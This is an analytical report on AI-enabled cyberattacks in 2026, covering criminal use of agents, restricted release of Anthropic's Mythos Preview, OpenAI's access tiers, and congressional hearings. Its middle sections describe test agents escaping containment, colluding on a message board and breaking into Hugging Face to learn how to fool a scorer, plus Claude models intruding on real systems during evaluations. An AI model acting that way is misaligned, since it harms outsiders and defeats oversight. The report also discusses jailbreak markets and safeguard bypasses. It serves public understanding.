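A Russian-speaking operation, which Anthropic linked to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to automatically rewrite malware that a security product had detected until the product no longer recognized it. Attackers have long rewritten malware to avoid detection, but defenders count on the effort this takes to slow them down. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

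A group in China, which included two undergraduates, used AI agents to search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One of its projects found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another, the group used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The group also tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organizations in several countries, but Anthropic doesn't report that it got in through any of the new flaws.

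In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist had Claude help write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the activist found the flaw. In a separate break-in, the activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

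Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is plausible, but it is the company's judgment, and nobody knows how far the same people would have got without AI.

| Case | Familiar part | New part |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Break-ins with standard tools | A model did most of the hands-on work |
| Criminals' zero-day | Getting past a login check | AI probably helped exploit an unknown flaw |
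| PROMPTSPY | Spying on a phone | A model chose actions while the malware ran |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Theft with stolen credentials | Mainly speed and scale |
| Russian espionage | Rewriting malware to avoid detection | Agents did it automatically |
| French-speaking activist | Breaking into websites | AI helped exploit an undocumented flaw on real sites |

### The trade in access

Few criminals seem to build their own models. Rapid7, a security company, found that most underground AI services depend on jailbreaks, disguised access to commercial models or altered open-weight models. Sellers offer subscriptions and customer support, as ordinary software companies do. Hackers also compare models and swap jailbreaks on forums, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

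Anthropic found criminals running attacks with account keys stolen from its customers. The victim is billed for the activity, which appears under the victim's name. Google saw state-linked groups trying to pool accounts and automate the creation of new ones, so that a ban on any single account would barely disrupt them. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously robbed hotel booking companies, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

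The quality of what criminals buy varies. One reseller that offered cheap access to Claude sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that in a ransomware case called JadePuffer, AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attack encrypted the data in a way that left no one able to recover it. A gang is unlikely to make much money from such an attack, but the victim still loses the data.

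### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the other cases, nobody intended an attack. Public accounts of the April briefings mention critical infrastructure, misuse of the models and Chinese copying, but not the risk that a company's own agents could break into other organizations during a test. The sessions were classified, so the public can't tell whether this risk came up.

The best-known incident happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that Anthropic had also used for Mythos Preview. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. They were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet, but they got around both restrictions.

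On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained "limited private data". They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, and some copied private test data into a public dataset.

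OpenAI's timeline describes a more serious breach than that summary does. According to the timeline, the agents reached administrator-level access, or something close to it, across several groups of servers and collected database and cloud credentials in four regions. The agents had also taken over a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud provider. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the provider's own platform was unharmed (*Scoop*, 2026).

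Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert only on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI didn't connect its test with the break-in until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

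Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and one team noticed the messages late that month. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't understand the significance of the messages.

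The incident also provides some evidence about how AI agents perform against human defenders, a question that AISI's tests have left open. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got into its servers, but by then they had spread widely. Many small utilities would probably take longer to shut them out. But few attackers could afford to run hundreds of agents powered by an advanced research model.

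### Why the agents did it

At OpenAI's invitation, three researchers from the nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

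Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they had read about ExploitGym online and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack gained them nothing. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

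The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment, and most went ahead anyway. It contains no sign that they aimed to harm Hugging Face as an end in itself. A model in a test can therefore endanger outsiders without a hostile goal if it is skilled and persistent enough and has a reason to obtain something on their computers.

An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 percent, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

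OpenAI limited the investigation to the period up to 13 July, which excluded the later takeover of its own research cluster. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, although METR said it had marked any important redactions. The researchers could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, even though agents using that model had taken part in the attack.

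Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticized these terms, and one argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* should not be called independent. That goes too far, since the researchers had the original messages and unedited reasoning from most of the agents involved. Their findings about the scale of the attack and its apparent motive are well supported, but they could not establish how common such behavior is or how it arose in training.

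### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organizations. The earliest took place in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until July.

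The runs used test environments from the company Irregular, which had also tested GPT-5.4. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Continued in all four runs |
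| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from three different situations. The model that stopped did so only after it had broken into a real company.

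Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't need the advanced skills that set Mythos Preview apart. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. A poorly defended utility could easily be breached in the same way without noticing.

Such events occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate could be much higher among runs with an open internet connection, because the total may include runs in which the connection was properly closed. Anthropic didn't say how many were open.

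Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view of both companies' cases, and in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* he called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". This view fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, because Claude used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents broke through controls the company had put in place to stop them.

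The two kinds of case may not stay separate for long. In August, an OpenAI presenter warned that attackers would soon deliberately build groups of cooperating agents, according to Axios. Anthropic's September report describes the students' group in China running "agent swarms", and by November Google had also seen attackers use teams of agents.

### Whether successful attacks have increased

The most relevant late-2026 study is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September. Google's analysts examined statistics on the disclosure and exploitation of vulnerabilities and concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both, as well as the types of flaws people find. These statistics are better evidence of a general trend than individual cases are.

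The number of exploited flaws is different from the number of successful attacks, because one flaw can let an attacker into a single company or into thousands. Suppose attackers exploited 20 of 1,000 serious flaws last year and 45 of 3,000 this year. The number exploited more than doubled while the share fell from 2 to 1.5 percent, but neither figure measures how many organizations were broken into.

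Faster exploitation can produce more victims even if the number of exploited flaws stays the same. If water utilities install a patch at a steady rate over 30 days, an attacker who needs 20 days to write an exploit will find a third of them still exposed, while one who needs two days will find 93 percent exposed. Mythos Preview wrote some N-day exploits within hours in Anthropic's tests, so speeding up exploitation is probably the most direct way for similar models to increase the number of successful attacks.

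Nobody seems to have published a count of successful attacks that separates the effect of AI from other causes. To produce one, the same insurers or investigators would have to record break-ins by the same rules before and after these models appeared, and note whether the attackers used AI. Even then, better detection could make attacks appear to rise, and defenders' use of AI could hide a real increase. Some increase seems likely because attackers now use these tools widely, but the public evidence doesn't show how large it is.

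## What restricting access achieved

Restricting Mythos Preview probably gave some large software makers a head start of several months over most attackers. Smaller organizations got much less. CISA, which would have to help water utilities through a wave of attacks, waited about two months for full access. OpenAI also released a model with similar test scores for general sale around the time of the House briefings. After that, the safeguards on commercial models mattered at least as much as Anthropic's list of approved organizations.

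### A list and a set of tiers

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. When it launched Project Glasswing, it named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Early news stories that gave a figure of about 40 seem to have left out the named partners, since Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50.

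The partners got the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code, testing compiled programs and staging mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic's credits covered heavy use at first, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic expected the partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

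Anthropic restricted access because it expected other developers to reach the same level of capability before long, perhaps including some who wouldn't deploy such a model safely. It wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to sell equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

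OpenAI let people apply for access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had started in February. In April it said it was extending the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. An individual who submits a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes, gets fewer refusals when asking about security. People who can show that they are professional defenders may ask for higher tiers. Only the highest tiers included GPT-5.4-Cyber, and at first OpenAI gave that model only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

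The two releases were therefore more alike than a comparison of 40 organizations with thousands of users suggests. Most of those users would get existing models with fewer refusals, and OpenAI didn't say how many would get GPT-5.4-Cyber. To get OpenAI's best tools, applicants had to fill in a separate form, and the programmer Simon Willison thought this didn't feel "particularly different" from Project Glasswing.

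OpenAI also warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero-data-retention agreements, under which it keeps no record of some business customers' requests. It said the models might also come with limits on access through other companies' platforms, where it can see less of who is asking and why. A security firm has good reasons to want no records kept, because its requests may describe unfixed holes in a client's network. But without records, OpenAI would struggle to notice an attack that someone had split into many harmless-looking requests.

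In May, OpenAI used a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, to illustrate the access tiers for its next model, GPT-5.5. The ordinary version refused to write an exploit but offered to help find vulnerable copies. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a dummy server to test it on, but wouldn't attack a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, also set up an attack on a live site.

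An identity check shows who opened an account, but not whose systems that person is testing or whether someone has since stolen the account. Criminals already run attacks with stolen keys. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a login designed to resist phishing.

### Objections to holding a model back

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, suspected that Anthropic had overstated the danger. His article *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a friend in cybersecurity who thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by praising a model that nobody else could evaluate. Another friend told him that outsiders could not tell justified alarm from advertising. Anthropic stood to gain free publicity by calling the model too dangerous to sell, but it also gave up general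 sales of its best model for two months.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, had been one of the more outspoken commentators in April. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he said he was "50/50" on the question. He withdrew his earlier description of Mythos Preview as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth. He still thought the alarm was justified, partly because governments and companies with inside information were acting as though Anthropic's claims were true. He also thought Anthropic wouldn't have published hashes of its undisclosed findings unless it was confident in them. It still isn't clear whether Anthropic has revealed those findings.

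AISI, a government body with no stake in the product, found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. Its tests answer much of the factual question, but they don't show that limiting access to about 50 organizations was the right response. Wiblin conceded that his critics were probably right that Anthropic could have released the model widely with very strict safeguards without much harm.

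OpenAI objected to restricting access on grounds of fairness. The company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Marcus credited Anthropic with restraint but made a broader complaint that, without government oversight, the public was "at the mercy of individual CEOs".

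Anthropic partly agreed, and suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such projects. The objection also applies to OpenAI's approach, because OpenAI wrote the criteria and decides who meets them. Still, an applicant OpenAI rejects can try to meet its published criteria, while an organization that Anthropic didn't pick had little guidance on how to qualify.

The difference matters most for small organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. This group included power and water organizations, which the first group had barely covered. But Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A utility with 8,000 customers falls far short of that number, however badly it needs help. Anthropic declined to name the new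 members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check how many of them run water systems.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations and people would probably need the best available tools. A company can't vet that many by hand. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, which security teams apply to join, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. The expanded program was very similar to the system OpenAI had described in April.

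The last objection, that delay only postpones the risk, is correct, and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. The benefit depends on how much defenders do with the time. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in pump-control software in May and releases a patch in July, and a utility installs it in September. If attackers get a comparable model in October, the delay has protected that utility. If they get one in August, the utility is exposed for a month. As of November, maintainers had still not patched most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

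### How quickly others caught up

On 7 May OpenAI wrote that it had released GPT-5.5 "two weeks ago", which puts the release on or about 23 April, the day of the House briefings. OpenAI began selling the model to the public around the time committee staff were hearing about similar models that only selected users could get. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's presenters mentioned the release.

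On 30 April, AISI published results showing a near-tie between the two models. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. The tie could mean that Anthropic had been too cautious. OpenAI had said in April that its existing safeguards reduced cyber risk enough for broad release, and that it expected versions of them to be enough for more powerful future models. The tie could also mean that OpenAI hadn't been cautious enough. Wiblin argued that if the two models really were equal, people should worry more, because the ability was spreading faster than expected.

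The tie in AISI's comparison doesn't show that the public could do everything Glasswing's partners could. The partners had a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one in the comparison, and ordinary customers met refusals that partners did not. But from late April, keeping this level of skill away from attackers depended largely on whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Anthropic's list had also failed in a small way. Members of a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had valid credentials. The group used details of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked from the AI training startup Mercor, to guess where to find the model. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April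 that the group still had access and had been using the model continuously.

According to Bloomberg, the group used the model only for harmless purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the intrusion from outside. If hobbyists could use the model for two weeks, an intelligence service might have done the same more quietly, and the restriction would not have delayed that service. Anthropic's later finding that no hackers had used its Mythos models is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only misuse that the company detected.

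Open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because nobody can withdraw one after its release. AISI tested two of the best in mid-2026 and found that they trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on AISI's short puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI put less weight on the network result because it has few such networks.

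Safeguards barely slowed these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model, refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although V4-Pro got less far on average.

AISI described the lag as preparation time for defenders, but warned against using it to project when open models would match newer closed ones. Counting from 7 April, a lag of four to seven months would have put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. AISI's estimate compares open models with closed ones released up to February, so it doesn't predict whether open models can match the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Matching that jump could take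 longer, or the gap could keep shrinking.

### Who had it in government

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Mythos Preview by 19 April, two sources told Axios. People familiar with the matter later confirmed this to Nextgov/FCW, according to Government Executive. Senator Mark Warner said the general who leads the NSA had briefed him and a colleague on the model.

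CISA did not have Mythos Preview at the time of the House briefings. Axios had reported this two days earlier, on 21 April, so the committee's staff could have raised it with Anthropic. The members who met the company on 13 May did ask about it. CISA received full access only around the second week of June, according to an official and another person quoted anonymously in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House cyber office had not told the agency clearly how to use the model. By then, large technology companies had been using it to search their own code for more than two months. No public account establishes why CISA had to wait.

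When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it wasn't offering the model to any US agency. It then gave the model to two government testers, AISI and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate, not to use in defending government networks.

The NSA's access is odd because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the designation in March. Yet by May, according to CyberScoop, the department said it was using Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities. This use makes it hard to believe that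 officials thought the model was unsafe, whatever they thought of the company.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reported in late August that Rita Lin, a judge in California, had found "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic was then considering an appeal to the full court. The September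 ruling left the company shut out of military contracts, but civilian agencies could use its models again.

### The general release and the withdrawal

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, and said the safeguards were "now robust enough". Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch, so it may have finished the work that week. Even so, the change was very fast, since Anthropic had called the ability too dangerous to sell nine weeks before the launch.

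Fable 5 runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or distillation. If a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 could exploit some Firefox flaws in Anthropic's own tests, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it says Opus 4.8 can't carry out the high-risk requests.

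Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably innocent requests, so that any trick that got past them would usually reach something harmless. The classifiers still intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping 30 days of records of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers. OpenAI had similarly limited zero data retention. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior, and found none, but AISI made progress toward one in a short first test.

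Glasswing's members got Mythos 5, the same model with the security safeguards lifted. Both versions cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept selling its older ones.

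The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

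If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security. Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But officials let the model return once Anthropic had added a classifier for this particular bypass, which fits the same conclusion. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the bypass more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work.

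Reactions to the withdrawal revived the argument about marketing. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the directive "cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic or had an extreme view of national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed the company for describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Girnus has a point about how the label spread, but Anthropic argued throughout the launch of Fable 5 that the public version was safe.

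Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop described as weeks of negotiation, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. The controls had cut Glasswing partners off from the stronger model that Anthropic had just given them for defense. The directive didn't cover Mythos Preview.

### The executive order

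On 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to make government involvement voluntary. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order required national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, then design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold. Participating developers would give the government access to the model up to 30 days before release.

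Two think tanks with different politics concluded that the system was not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the removal of Fable 5 and reports that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar argument and noted that officials had reportedly finished the framework but not published it.

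The withdrawal is imperfect evidence for this view because the Commerce Department used export controls, which predate the order. It probably had the same effect on companies, though, because a developer that has seen officials take a rival's product off the market in one evening has a strong reason to volunteer. After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. During the dispute, it had argued that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

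In April, Anthropic's list and OpenAI's vetting were the main limits on who could use these models. Within three months, the government had overruled one company and slowed the other, so by July neither fully controlled its own release decisions.

### How long the head start lasted

The length of the head start depends on what counts as an attacker having the same ability.

| Point at which attackers might catch up | Date | Time after 7 April |
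|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 goes on general sale with safeguards | About 23 April | 16 days |
| Fable 5 goes on general sale with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, if AISI's lag held | August to November | 4 to 7 months |
| Many other companies have similar models, by Anthropic's June forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

The first two rows matter only for attackers who can get past the safeguards. Some can, but jailbreaks take effort, often unlock only a narrow behavior and may get the attacker's account banned. The third row applies to attackers who lack that skill and download whatever model is free. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for most criminals, though a major caveat is that open-weight developers may not have matched the April jump on schedule. For a well-resourced government it could be a few weeks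 or nothing, since it might have its own methods, break the safeguards or steal access. Every figure is slightly higher for some partners, who had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

The organizations that joined on 2 June, including those in power and water, started eight weeks later and had about two to five months by the same estimate. CISA had about the same, minus whatever time it lost waiting for instructions.

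Nobody can measure how much harm the restriction prevented, because there is no comparison case. If Mythos Preview had been on general sale behind strict safeguards in April, some attackers would have broken the safeguards, but thousands more defenders would also have had the model, including people who maintain computers at small utilities. OpenAI's wider program is a poor comparison because it involved different models and users. The two releases also affected each other, since a flaw that one company's customers fix is fixed for everyone.

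The lack of a visible disaster in the first months is weak evidence that restricting access worked. Wiblin listed several explanations for it: the safeguards were working, most break-ins hadn't come to light, attackers were slow to change their habits, or Mythos Preview was far ahead of anything they could get. Only the last would make the restriction the main reason. The announcement itself may also have led defenders to look harder at their software and attackers to conclude that searching for flaws was worth trying.

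Investigators could partly check whether the head start prevented harm by studying the flaws that Glasswing partners found. For each flaw, they could record when it was patched, when most users had installed the patch, and when attackers first exploited it, if they ever did. The head start most likely prevented harm where attackers began exploiting a flaw only after most users had installed the patch. Anthropic's public dashboard doesn't track installation or attacks, so nobody outside the companies can do this check yet.

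## What Congress did after the briefings

Between May and early December 2026, members of Congress watched demonstrations, held hearings, wrote letters and drafted bills about AI models that can hack. As of 4 December, none of the main bills had become law. At first, members mostly asked what the models could do and how federal agencies could get them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they also asked why AI companies had lost control of their own tests.

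No public source attributes any of this to the April staff briefings. The July break-in explains the change of subject much better, since several of the later letters and bills cite it.

### The demonstration on 13 May

Logan Graham, who had testified in December, led Anthropic's live demonstration of Mythos Preview with Josh Tilstra of the company's national security policy team. According to CyberScoop, three senior members of the House Homeland Security Committee missed it: Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's top Democrat; Andy Ogles, who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee; and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's top Democrat. Ramirez's staff planned to brief her afterwards.

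Members asked whether federal agencies were using the model, where CISA stood, and what effect the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation was having. Government Executive reported that they also discussed keeping advanced chips from China and what the models meant for local governments and water systems. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, who listed the topics but not Anthropic's answers.

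A committee aide left the session convinced that federal agencies, including civilian ones, urgently needed the best American models. This was a reasonable conclusion for a committee that oversees CISA, and it suited Anthropic, which wanted agencies to use its products. CISA got full access about a month later, but nothing public shows that the session helped. It is unclear whether committee Democrats ever got the classified briefing they were requesting at the time.

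### The hearing on 4 June

Ogles held a public hearing three weeks later, with four witnesses under oath. None worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, although both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which Chris Meserole runs. According to the transcript at Tech Policy Press, Ogles asked his colleagues to imagine a Chinese state hacker who was already inside the power grid and water systems and had a model like Mythos Preview. He promised to watch how CISA used early access to new models under Trump's executive order to give infrastructure operators practical help.

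Ogles asked how state and local governments could keep up. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, suggested cybersecurity grants. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser whose company sells security tools for AI-written code, thought software suppliers should use the best models to fix their own products. He also wanted Congress to pass the PILLAR Act, which would give state and local governments more resources.

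Cable doubted that finding flaws faster would help much by itself, because maintainers had fixed only 6 percent of the roughly 1,500 that Anthropic had reported. He wanted developers to prevent whole classes of flaw, for example by rewriting critical programs in languages that rule out most memory errors. He said AI could now do some security overhauls in weeks for thousands of dollars that once took years and cost millions. This approach would benefit Cable's company, but it does address the patching backlog. A water utility would still have to install the rewritten software.

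Meserole told the subcommittee that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and he suspected distillation was partly responsible. In April, Helen Toner had been more doubtful about how much distillation helps Chinese companies. Joyce said criminals could buy jailbreaks for as little as $99 a month.

Democrats called the executive order's voluntary approach dangerously insufficient, according to Legis1. In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, Thompson (2026) agreed that the problem needed close cooperation between government and industry, but worried about the Trump administration's part in it. The committee's own summary, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), includes none of this. The only members it quotes are Republicans, and it does not quote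 Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The hearing produced a public record but led to no immediate legislation.

### Garbarino and the banking system

In late June, Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, told Punchbowl News about a closed demonstration. According to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), he said Anthropic told Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. He said the model did so, then found and fixed the same flaw.

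The article gives no date, so this may have been the 13 May session. It also doesn't specify whether the system was a copy of real banking software or a mock-up, whether someone had planted the flaw, or how many attempts the model needed. A mock bank with one obvious flaw would be an easy target, so a viewer couldn't have judged from the withdrawal alone how well the model would do against a real bank. The result is plausible, though, because in May Anthropic had published a test in which the model took a simulated $35 million from smart contracts.

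Garbarino called what he saw "scary" and wanted Congress to act, but said, "I don't know what the answer is." He thought 95 percent of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on in AI. He praised Trump's executive order and backed a federal framework that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were proposing.

### Letters after the Hugging Face break-in

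After the break-in, Ogles and Ramirez wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 31 July to request a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they raised concerns that the models had overcome controls meant to contain them and that OpenAI seemed not to have noticed in time to stop them.

Ogles and Ramirez also pointed out that safeguards can hinder defenders. A security team investigating a break-in may need to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does. The model may refuse because an attacker could ask the same thing.

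The letter set no deadline and asked for no documents. Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026) reported the letter on 3 August and included no reply from OpenAI. It isn't publicly known whether the briefing took place.

On 10 August House Democrats sent longer lists of questions to both companies. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the one to Anthropic. Some members may have signed both, so the total number of signers may be lower than 51. The members asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether any had evaded its safety controls. They asked Anthropic what it had changed since its own incidents, and they called for hearings. METR's investigation answered some of the questions about OpenAI. Neither company's reply to the letters seems to be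 public.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went further and sent Altman 16 questions, due by 1 October, about a planned Senate subcommittee investigation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Its witnesses included METR's president, Chris Painter; the head of the testing group Apollo Research; and an executive from Dragos, which protects industrial equipment (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Painter told senators that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to supervise.

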